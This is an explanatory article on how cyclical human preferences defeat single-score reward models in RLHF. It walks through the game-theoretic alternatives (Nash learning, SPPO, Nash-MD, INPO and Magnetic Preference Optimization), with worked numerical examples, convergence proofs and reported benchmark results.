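# Non-transitive human preferences in RLHF and Magnetic Preference Optimization

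## Why can a single reward score not represent preferences that form a cycle?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used way to fit a language model's answers to people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score each answer, and further training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. Giving each answer a single score ranks the answers from worst to best, but people's preferences do not always fit a ranking. Most people in a group may prefer answer c to b and b to a, yet most may also prefer a to c. Preferences that form a cycle like this are called intransitive or non-transitive.

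Several research groups have responded by dropping the score and treating training as a game between two language models. Mingzhi Wang, Yaodong Yang and colleagues at Peking University and partner institutions posted one such method, Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), in October 2024. Its value depends partly on what happens when a single score is fitted to cyclical preferences, and on how often such preferences occur.

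### How RLHF turns comparisons into a score

RLHF treats a language model as a policy, written π, which assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt. Labellers look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices a reward model, usually a language model with a numerical output, learns a score r(y). The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that

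P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The left-hand side is the chance that a labeller prefers y to y′. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, traces the formula to Bradley and Terry in 1952 and, independently, to Zermelo in 1929. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Two people can therefore make identical choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all.

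Training then looks for the policy that maximises

(average of r(y) under π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which is normally the model before this stage. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

### The proof

Suppose the majority prefers a to c, c to b, and b to a. A score that agrees with all three majorities would need

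r(a) > r(c) > r(b) > r(a),

and no number is greater than itself. The argument makes no use of σ, so it rules out every kind of score. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove the converse too: if there are no ties, a score that orders every pair correctly exists exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

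Changing the distribution of the noise added to each score does not make cycles possible. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) considers any model in which each option has a fixed quality plus independent, identically distributed noise. The difference between two such noise terms is symmetric around zero, so the option with the higher quality wins more than half the time. Preferences therefore follow the ranking by quality and cannot form a cycle.

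The Bradley–Terry model demands more than a ranking. Taking the log-odds of a preference, log(P/(1 − P)), turns the formula into a plain difference of scores, and around a loop the differences cancel:

[r(a) − r(c)] + [r(c) − r(b)] + [r(b) − r(a)] = 0.

In a cycle, all three log-odds are positive, so their sum cannot be zero. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, give the general condition that scores exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every triple. Preferences can violate this condition without forming a cycle. If x beats y 90% of the time and y beats z 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model requires x to beat z 98.8% of the time (odds of 81 to 1). If the true figure is 60%, x, y and z still have a clear order, but no Bradley–Terry scores fit them.

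### A worked example

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models with general preferences, gives an example with three responses. Response b beats a with probability 0.9, c beats b with probability 0.9, and a beats c with probability 0.8. The rest of the argument follows from these three numbers by arithmetic.

Suppose labellers compare each pair equally often. The maximum-likelihood Bradley–Terry fit then makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If each response is compared once with each rival, a wins 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 times on average, b wins 1.0 times and c wins 1.1 times. The scores of a, b and c are therefore −s, 0 and s, where σ(s) + σ(2s) = 1.1, which gives s ≈ 0.134.

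| Comparison | True probability | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| b beats a | 90% | 53% |
| c beats b | 90% | 53% |
| c beats a | 20% | 57% |

The fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts preferences hardly better than a coin toss. Its average log loss, the usual measure of error for predicted probabilities, is 0.689, compared with 0.693 for the coin and 0.384 for the true probabilities. The fit is poor because the log-odds around the loop are 2.20, 2.20 and 1.39, which sum to 5.78, while the model can only produce log-odds that sum to zero. Singh and Davidov's method splits each of these values into a part that some ranking could produce and a cyclic part that no ranking could. The cyclic part is 1.93 in every comparison, and the ranking part is at most 0.54 in size.

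A policy that maximises this reward always answers c, and an opponent that always answers a beats it 80% of the time. A KL penalty reduces these losses but does not eliminate the problem. The 2024 version of *COMAL* shows that the optimal policy under this penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and renormalises. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, that policy answers a, b and c about 5%, 20% and 75% of the time, and still loses to a constant a in 65% of comparisons. Always answering a or b instead of c would be worse, because b beats a constant a, and c beats a constant b, 90% of the time.

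The mix of comparisons in the data can also determine which response ranks first. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) explains that when no scores fit the preferences exactly, maximum likelihood finds the closest approximation that scores can represent. With win-or-lose data, even a balanced design does not cleanly recover the ranking part of the preferences, and an unbalanced design can do far worse. If labellers never compare a with c, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly and predicts that c beats a 98.8% of the time, when the true rate is 20%. If they instead never compare a with b, a ranks first, and the model predicts that a beats b 97% of the time, when the true rate is 10%.

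### Where a cycle can come from

A group can have cyclical preferences even when each member ranks the responses consistently. In the classic example, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, a third of the people rank three responses a, c, b, a third rank them c, b, a, and a third rank them b, a, c. Two thirds then prefer a to c, two thirds prefer c to b, and two thirds prefer b to a. Each response wins equally often overall, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

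The same pattern can come from one person. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), describe a student whose advisor picks a meeting place three times a week. Over many choices, the advisor picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. Each day she chose the place nearest to where she was teaching, so her ranking was consistent within a day but changed from day to day, which makes her choices look irrational when combined.

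A mixture of consistent rankings can produce a cycle, but only one of limited strength. If someone ranks x over y on 90% of occasions and y over z on 90%, both hold on at least 80%, and on all of those x must rank over z. The general condition, which Regenwetter and colleagues call the triangle inequality, is P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) − P(x ≻ z) ≤ 1. The three probabilities around a loop can therefore sum to at most 2, which is their sum in the Condorcet case. In the *COMAL* example they sum to 2.6, so no mixture of consistent rankings could generate them. If each judge has a fixed choice for every pair, at least 60% of the judges must hold the full cycle themselves. The example is therefore useful for stress-testing an algorithm but unrealistic as a model of a human population.

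Mixing people's preferences can also break the Bradley–Terry model without creating a cycle. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues note that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models need not be a Bradley–Terry model. A single score can then mispredict how often people prefer one response to another. But if the two models have equal weights, their mixture never produces a cycle. If u and v are the first response's score minus the second's under each model, the first response is preferred more often when σ(u) + σ(v) exceeds 1. This happens only when u + v is positive, so the sum of the two models' scores ranks every pair correctly.

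### How common are cycles?

The evidence that individual people hold cyclical preferences predates RLHF, and psychologists still dispute it. Some experiments, like May (1954), ask many people to choose once between each pair of options, then count the cyclical triples. Tversky (1969) showed participants five gambles two at a time, repeated each of the ten pairs 20 times, and counted a participant as preferring x to y if they chose x in most trials. Papers on language models often cite May and Tversky as proof that people's preferences are intransitive.

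Regenwetter and colleagues dispute both ways of measuring intransitivity. The number of cycles is a poor measure of how far someone is from a consistent ranking, since reversing a single pair in a ranking of 102 items can create one cycle or a hundred. Majorities over repeated trials are misleading in the same way as the advisor's choices. Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequality on Tversky's data and on data from more than 20 other studies of humans and animals, and found violations about as often as chance would produce, within the usual 5% error rate. *Risky decision making* (2016) adds that recent attempts to replicate Tversky's study did not find the pattern he reported.

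Whether individual people's preferences form cycles is still disputed. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's lottery task and find many individual data sets in which the majority choices form cycles, as their model of the choice process predicts. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disputes the assumption that people draw afresh from a mixture of rankings each time they choose. The replications are evidence against the idea that a person has one stable ranking and sometimes makes errors. They are weaker evidence against a ranking that shifts, because shifting rankings can also produce majority cycles.

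This dispute matters less for RLHF than it might seem, because the training data pool choices from many people and occasions, and pooling consistent rankings can produce a cycle. How often real pools contain a cycle matters more, and that varies with the material. Liu, Long and colleagues simulated every possible division of a population among the six rankings of three responses and found that about 6% of divisions give a cycle. The simulation doesn't show which of these populations exist. Real majorities can all fit a single ranking. Cattelan reprints the choices 303 Vienna economics students made between pairs of six foreign universities, and all fifteen majorities agree with the order London, Paris, St. Gallen, Barcelona, Milan, Stockholm.

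Liu, Long and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability of a majority cycle when at least three labellers each independently draw a random strict ranking of n responses. If all rankings are equally likely, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. A bound of the same form holds under the Luce model, in which a labeller builds a ranking from the top down and picks each next response with probability proportional to its weight λ, as long as the weights stay within fixed limits.

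The theorem concerns a single cycle somewhere among many responses. Three labellers who rank three responses at random produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so the expected number of cycles is between six and seven. More importantly, the chance that a labeller in the Luce model ranks i over j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with r = log λ, so a reward score fits the population as a whole perfectly. The cycles arise by chance in the majority votes of small panels, and for a fixed set of responses with different weights they become less likely as the panel grows. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect cycles in the preferences of a large population.

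Most measurements of cyclical preferences between chatbot answers come from AI judges, which are language models that compare two answers in place of a person. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judges compare answers from sets of three models to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a common benchmark. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on 21% to 23%.

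A judge that decided each of three comparisons by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so the weaker judge's rate is close to that of pure noise. Much of that noise is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. This bias affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where swapping the order never changed its verdict, which suggests that some of its intransitivity is real. Among the prompting methods, a checklist reduced cycles slightly, while step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) takes the limited success of prompting as a reason to look for the conditions that produce the cycles.

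Xu and colleagues found no outright cycle among 20 models when they pooled verdicts over all instructions, so averaging removed most of the problem. Cycles seem to occur on single prompts and in close comparisons, and RLHF also compares responses at this level. Both judges are long out of date, and the stronger one produced cycles much less often, so these rates probably overstate the problem for current judges.

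### What replaces the score

The direct remedy is a preference model, which takes two responses together and returns P(y ≻ y′), the probability that y is preferred to y′. The only constraint is that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to 1. The usual design puts the prompt and both responses into one input and trains a language model to predict which response is preferred. This design can represent any cycle, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe two drawbacks in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. Comparing K responses with one another takes on the order of K² runs of the model, while a reward model needs K. The prediction also changes with the order of the responses, even after training on shuffled pairs.

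Their alternative, the general preference embedding model, gives each response a vector v in place of a single number. In two dimensions the log-odds that response i beats response j are

s(i ≻ j) = v_i1 · v_j2 − v_i2 · v_j1,

and with more dimensions the model adds up several such terms. Swapping i and j flips the sign, so order cannot matter, and K responses again need only K runs. Geometrically, i beats j when the shorter turn from i to j is anticlockwise. Three vectors can therefore beat one another in a ring. Place c, b and a at 0°, 120° and 240° with lengths 1.27, 2.01 and 1.27, and the formula returns the probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 of the running example. If every vector has the form (r, 1), the formula reduces to r_i − r_j, the Bradley–Terry model. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough dimensions the model can reproduce any set of pairwise log-odds.

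Allowing cycles makes a model harder to fit. Makhijani and Ugander prove that a model which describes each option by a vector of parameters cannot both allow cycles and have a concave log-likelihood, the property that guarantees a single peak. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability above ½. Averaging the inputs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A) gives a comparison of the mean vector with itself, which must have probability ½, but concavity would force it above ½. Neural networks have no guarantee of a single peak anyway, so losing it matters little for language models.

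Zhang and colleagues tested their model on four sets of cyclical comparisons built from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers. Their model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while a Bradley–Terry reward model predicted 50% to 63%. The gap follows from how the test was built, because no ranking can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench does not isolate cycles, so these gains may simply reflect the extra flexibility of a vector.

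With a preference model, there is no longer a highest score to train towards. In the running example, every response loses heavily to some other response, so we have to define "best" differently. One way to do this is through the game between two policies.

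## What is the Nash equilibrium of a preference game, and how do Nash learning and SPPO look for it?

In the preference game, the opponent can choose any policy, and the solution is a policy that wins at least half the time whatever the opponent chooses. Fixing one opponent in advance would not help in the running example, where b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% and a beats c 80%, because the best reply to each response is the worst reply to another.

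### The game and its 50% guarantee

Two players each pick a policy. Both policies answer the same prompt, and the preference model gives the probability that the first answer wins. The average of this probability over prompts and answers is the win rate P(π₁ ≻ π₂). The first player wants it high and the second wants it low, so the first player's problem is

max over π₁ of min over π₂ of P(π₁ ≻ π₂).

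*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed training language models towards a Nash equilibrium of the preference game. When both players use an equilibrium policy, neither gains by switching to another.

The 50% guarantee follows from symmetry. Let v be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the second player can keep the first player's win rate from exceeding v, and so can guarantee 1 − v. Both players choose from the same policies, and P(π₁ ≻ π₂) = 1 − P(π₂ ≻ π₁), so they can guarantee the same win rate. Hence v = 1 − v, which gives v = 1/2. An equilibrium policy therefore wins at least 50% of the time against any opponent. No policy can guarantee more, because the opponent could copy it. A policy treats each prompt separately, so the argument also holds for each prompt, and the formulas below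 omit the prompt.

The best-reply win rate, the highest win rate that any opponent achieves against a policy, measures how far that policy is from equilibrium. Checking single responses is enough, since a mixture's win rate is an average of theirs. The papers usually report the duality gap,

max over π₁ of P(π₁ ≻ π) − min over π₂ of P(π ≻ π₂),

which in this game is twice the best-reply win rate's excess over one half.

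In the running example, a policy that uses all three responses is an equilibrium if each response wins half the time against it. For response a, the condition is 0.5π(a) + 0.1π(b) + 0.8π(c) = 0.5, which simplifies to 4π(b) = 3π(c). The condition for b gives π(a) = π(c). The equilibrium probabilities of a, b and c are therefore 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11.

In any cycle of three, a response's weight is proportional to how far the win rate between the other two is from 50%. If a beat c 90% of the time instead of 80%, the equilibrium would play each response a third of the time, so a would become less likely even though it wins more often. Every opponent here wins exactly 50% of the time against the equilibrium policy, so none can exploit it the way a policy that always plays a exploits one that always plays c.

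### Why mirror descent moves away from the equilibrium

A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to write down these equations, so practical methods improve a policy in steps. The natural method is self-play, in which the current policy is its own opponent. Mirror descent, also known in this form as Hedge or multiplicative weights, raises the probability of responses that beat the current policy:

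π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t.

Here η is the step size, and Z_t is the sum of the numerators over all responses, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

This update looks as if it should lead to the equilibrium, but when the equilibrium π* uses every response, it moves the policy away. The change in KL divergence from one step is

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) − KL(π*‖π_t) = log Z_t − η P(π* ≻ π_t).

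Since every response ties with π*, so does every policy, and the last term is η/2. Jensen's inequality for the logarithm gives

log Z_t = log Σ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) ≥ η Σ π_t(y) P(y ≻ π_t) = η/2,

because a policy wins exactly half the time against itself. The divergence therefore never falls. It stays the same only if all responses have equal win rates against π_t, which for a policy that uses every response means that π_t is already an equilibrium.

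Take one step in the running example from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the starting point that Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues use, with η = 5. The win rates of a, b and c against this policy are 0.39, 0.46 and 0.64. Multiplying each probability by exp(5 × win rate) and renormalising gives about (0.10, 0.36, 0.54). Log Z is 2.621 against η/2 = 2.5, so the divergence rises by 0.121, from 0.122 to 0.243. Further steps continue the pattern:

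| Step | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | KL(π*‖π) | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.122 | c, 64% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.243 | c, 61% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.435 | a, 68% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.565 | a, 72% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.761 | a, 65% |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 1.005 | b, 75% |

The policy follows the cycle from b to c to a. The best-reply win rate can fall, as it does after the first step, but the divergence grows at every step. The outward drift is roughly proportional to η², so smaller steps slow it but don't reverse it.

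The proof requires the equilibrium to give every response positive probability. If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium puts all its probability on it, P(π* ≻ π_t) exceeds one half, and the extra term can pull the policy towards the equilibrium. Mirror descent's failure therefore comes from cyclic preferences, which were the reason for framing the problem as a game.

### Averaging past policies works, but at a cost

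Mirror descent still finds the equilibrium in another sense: the average of all its past policies approaches it. The win rate of y against this average policy is the average of its win rates along the way. Taking logarithms of the update and adding up T steps shows that this average exceeds one half by at most

log(1/π₁(y)) / (ηT) + η/8.

The second term comes from the outward drift, since log Z_t − η/2 is at most η²/8. With n responses, a uniform start and the best choice of η, the excess is at most √(log n / 2T). For three responses and 1,000 steps, no opponent can beat the average policy more than 52.3% of the time.

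This is average-iterate convergence. Last-iterate convergence is a stronger property, in which the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium. In the table, the best reply beats the step-5 policy 75% of the time, but beats the average of the six policies only 58% of the time. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) improves the duality-gap bound from order 1/√T to order 1/T with optimistic mirror descent, which also uses a guess at the next step's win rates.

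The average policy answers each prompt with a past model picked at random. Using it requires keeping every past model available, and Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues know of no one who has done this with language models. Averaging the models' weights leaves only one model to keep, but a neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so the averaged model may not behave like the average policy.

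In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) base their method, SPO, on average-iterate convergence. They prove that one policy playing against itself is enough, because two players who start with the same policy and use the same update rule would make identical moves at every step. In practice, SPO samples several behaviours, uses each one's win rate against the others as its reward, and passes that reward to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

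Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small games and simulated control tasks, not on language models. With three options and cyclical group preferences, SPO recovered the equilibrium almost exactly, while training on a reward model typically led to always choosing one option. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot moved around a plane, and each final position lost to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it. The equilibrium spreads evenly over all directions. During training, the robot's final position moved in full circles and matched the equilibrium only on average. The practical version of SPO nevertheless returns the single policy that does best on validation data, which the theorem does not cover.

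### SPPO: mirror descent as a regression

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) adapts the mirror-descent step to language models. Its name is nearly the same as SPO's, but Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed it independently. The logarithm of the update is

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t.

Nobody can compute Z_t exactly, because it sums over every possible response. SPPO replaces log Z_t with the constant η/2 and trains the next policy to minimise the average, over responses y sampled from π_t, of

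[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(P(y ≻ π_t) − ½)]².

A response should become more likely if it wins more than half the time and less likely if it wins less than half. The win rate is estimated by comparing a few sampled responses.

By the Jensen argument above, η/2 is never larger than log Z_t, so the target probabilities generally add up to more than 1. In the worked step they add up to 1.13, so the regression can't match them all exactly. The error in that step is modest, and Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues found that SPPO cycles in this example much as mirror descent does. Wu and colleagues prove that the duality gap shrinks at order 1/√T, but their theorem is for the average of all past policies, computed with the exact normaliser. The version they ran uses the constant η/2 and keeps the last policy.

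For their main experiment, posted in May 2024, Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. They split about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback evenly across three rounds. In each round, the model generated five answers per prompt. PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, compared the answers, and training used only the highest- and lowest-rated ones.

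The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's own answers. The table gives win rates in percent, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. The comparison methods are iterated versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to pairs of answers under the Bradley–Terry model, and identity preference optimization (IPO), which does not assume that model.

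| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 17.1 | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 |
| Iterative DPO | 17.1 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 |
| Iterative IPO | 17.1 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 |

SPPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 22.9% to 38.8%. However, SPPO's lead over DPO depends on who did the tuning. Another team's public model, trained from the same Mistral model with three rounds of DPO, scored 26.4%, about two points below SPPO.

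These results show that SPPO was a good training method in 2024, but not that it found an equilibrium. When PairRM was the judge, the final IPO model beat the final SPPO model. An equilibrium policy of PairRM's preference game would not lose to any other policy more than half the time, so SPPO had not solved the game it was training on. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to PairRM's bias towards long answers, which IPO exploited. That may explain why GPT-4-Turbo ranked the two models differently.

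The theory does not predict an equilibrium after three rounds. Even with only three possible responses, its bound would allow the best reply to beat the average policy as often as 93% of the time. The theorem also requires a small step size, while the experiment used η = 1000. At that value, a one-percentage-point advantage in win rate should multiply a response's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An exact update would therefore move the policy almost entirely to the best reply, so the short training in each round presumably kept the policy close to the previous one. *S-SPPO* (2026), a later variant, adjusts the regression target according to how similar the winning and losing answers are in meaning.

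### Nash-MD: a penalty that makes the last policy converge

Munos and colleagues get last-iterate convergence by changing the game. In the regularised game, each player pays a penalty of strength α for leaving a reference policy π_ref, and the first player's payoff becomes

P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − α KL(π₁‖π_ref) + α KL(π₂‖π_ref).

This game has exactly one equilibrium, in which π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/α). It generally differs from the original game's equilibrium. The 50% guarantee now applies to the payoff after penalties, so an opponent that moves further from the reference policy can win more than half the time.

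How much this matters depends on α. In the running example, with (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) as the reference policy and α = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium is about (0.27, 0.28, 0.45), and an opponent who always answers c beats it 53% of the time. With α = 1, the equilibrium stays close to the reference policy, and the same opponent wins 63% of the time.

The algorithm, Nash-MD, first forms a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies,

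π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηα) · π_ref(y)^(ηα),

and then takes a mirror-descent step from this mixture, with the mixture also serving as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_mix)).

Munos and colleagues prove that the divergence from the regularised equilibrium π*_α satisfies

KL(π*_α‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηα) KL(π*_α‖π_t) + 2η².

The η² term allows for an outward drift like the one in plain mirror descent. The pull towards the reference policy adds a contraction proportional to η, which outweighs the drift when the steps are small. With step sizes η_t = 2/(α(t + 2)), the divergence after T steps is at most 8/(α²(T + 1)). The method only needs to keep the current and reference policies in memory.

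The experiment, posted in December 2023, trained models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The policies and the 3-billion-parameter preference model were versions of T5, a Google language model. The preference model reached 78% accuracy on held-out human judgements, against 76% for a reward model of the same size. After the policies had trained for 10,000 steps, PaLM 2 Large, a much larger model, compared their summaries, with 2,000 samples per pair of policies and a margin of error of at most 2.3 points.

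The best Nash-MD policy used a weight of 0.125 for the reference policy in the mixture. It beat the starting model 98.2% of the time, ordinary RLHF 59.8% and plain self-play 59.2%. It also beat two policies made by averaging past model weights, 60% and 55% of the time. None of the 13 other policies beat it, as one would hope near an equilibrium, but there are far more possible opponents than these 13.

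The choice of opponent matters in training. A policy trained only to beat the starting model did so 94% of the time but lost to the RLHF policy 85% of the time. The self-play policy roughly tied with the RLHF policy, so just replacing the reward model with a preference model brought no clear gain here. Munos and colleagues caution that the RLHF comparison also depends on the quality of the learned reward and preference models, and that they were not trying to show that one method is better.

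The proof does not cover the version of the algorithm used in the experiment, which takes ordinary gradient steps, mixes the two policies one token at a time instead of over whole responses, and tunes the mixing weight separately. At the experiment's α of 0.008, the theorem bounds the divergence after 10,000 steps by 12.5, which is too loose to be very informative. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) narrows this gap by proving last-iterate convergence for parameterized policies, instead of for policies whose response probabilities can each change freely.

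*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces INPO, which applies mirror descent to the regularised game. Its loss needs only winning and losing answers, not estimated win rates. The paper proves that the last policy converges to the regularised equilibrium at a rate of order 1/T. With a model based on Llama-3-8B, INPO scored 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 32.8% for SPPO from the same starting model.

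Both Nash-MD and INPO converge to the regularised equilibrium, not the original one. A weaker penalty brings the two equilibria closer together, but under Nash-MD's bound, reducing the penalty weight α by a factor of ten multiplies the number of steps needed by a hundred. Magnetic Preference Optimization keeps the penalty and updates the reference policy instead.

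## How does Magnetic Preference Optimization work, and what has been proved about it?

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) has two nested loops. The inner loop trains the policy towards the equilibrium of the regularised game while the reference policy stays fixed. The outer loop makes the resulting policy the new reference and restarts the inner loop. In theory, this process converges to the equilibrium of the original game, although the proof that applies to a KL penalty gives no convergence rate. The algorithm MPO's developers ran on language models differs from the one in the proof, and this difference can make the policy diverge instead of converge.

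### The inner loop: magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, developed magnetic mirror descent for two-player games such as poker. In the preference game, the next policy is the one that maximises

P(π ≻ π_k) − α KL(π‖π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_k).

The first term favours responses that beat the current policy π_k, and the last keeps the step small. The middle term pulls the policy towards the reference policy, which the paper calls the magnet. Without it, the update is plain mirror descent. The solution is

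π_{k+1}(y) ∝ [π_k(y) · π_ref(y)^(ηα) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_k))]^(1/(1+ηα)).

The opponent here is the current policy itself, not a mixture as in Nash-MD.

Sokota and colleagues prove that the divergence from the regularised equilibrium π*_α shrinks geometrically:

KL(π*_α‖π_{k+1}) ≤ KL(π*_α‖π_1) · (1/(1 + ηα))^k, provided η ≤ α/L².

L limits how fast win rates change when the opponent changes. In a preference game, L can be the largest gap between any pairwise preference and 50%.

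The condition on η controls the outward drift that ruins plain mirror descent. Each step uses win rates against the old policy, which are slightly out of date once the policy has moved. In the proof, this error adds at most η²L² · KL(π_{k+1}‖π*_α) to the divergence. The penalty subtracts ηα times the same quantity, and also ηα · KL(π*_α‖π_{k+1}). If η ≤ α/L², the penalty cancels the error, which leaves

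(1 + ηα) KL(π*_α‖π_{k+1}) ≤ KL(π*_α‖π_k).

In the running example, no preference differs from one half by more than 0.4, so L = 0.4. With α = 0.2, the largest permitted step size is 1.25, and each step removes at least a fifth of the divergence, so reducing it a hundredfold takes at most 21 steps. With α = 0.02, the guaranteed reduction is 0.25% per step, and the same hundredfold reduction could take more than 1,800 steps.

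Sokota and colleagues show that this update is equivalent to mirror descent on the regularised game with step size η/(1 + ηα). INPO also uses mirror descent on this game, so the 1/T rate in the INPO paper and the geometric rate here come from different analyses and step sizes, not from different kinds of update.

### The outer loop: moving the reference policy

The inner loop alone, like Nash-MD and INPO, reaches only the regularised game's equilibrium. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) removes the resulting bias by solving a sequence of regularised games, each using the previous game's equilibrium as its reference policy. The penalty strength α can stay constant because penalising departures from the original game's equilibrium doesn't move that equilibrium.

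The table shows three exact rounds of the running example with α = 0.2. For comparison, the original equilibrium π* is about (0.36, 0.27, 0.36).

| Round | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | KL(π*‖π) | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.122 | c, 64.0% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.057 | c, 56.9% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.028 | a, 55.1% |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.014 | a, 54.5% |

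The policy still circles the equilibrium, but it now spirals inwards, and the divergence roughly halves in each round.

The cleanest explanation comes from a lemma by Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, whose COMAL algorithm has the same outer loop. If π is the equilibrium of the game with reference π_ref, then

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = P(y ≻ π)/α − log Z,

where Z is the normaliser. Averaging this equation over responses from π* gives KL(π*‖π_ref) − KL(π*‖π) on the left. Averaging it over responses from π gives KL(π‖π_ref). Subtracting one result from the other removes log Z:

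KL(π*‖π) = KL(π*‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref) − (P(π* ≻ π) − ½)/α.

The last bracket is never negative, because π* wins at least half the time against any policy. The divergence from π* therefore falls by at least KL(π‖π_ref), the distance the policy moved. In the running example every policy ties with π*, so the fall equals that distance, which is 0.065 in the first round and 0.029 in the second.

Plain mirror descent has almost the same formula, with 1/α as the step size, but it uses win rates against the old policy rather than the new one, as an exact round does. An exact round is hard to compute directly because the new policy appears on both sides of its equation. The inner loop is there to solve that equation.

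The choice of α trades the difficulty of each inner problem against the number of outer rounds. Near the equilibrium of the running example, an exact round with α = 0.2 divides the divergence by about 2.1. With α = 1, each inner problem is much easier, but an exact round reduces the divergence by only about 4%.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wang and colleagues state in Lemma 3.3 that every exact round strictly reduces the divergence from the original equilibrium, unless the policy is already there. Their proof differentiates KL(π_ref‖π), but the game penalises KL(π‖π_ref). The lemma still holds, because the argument above uses the correct penalty.

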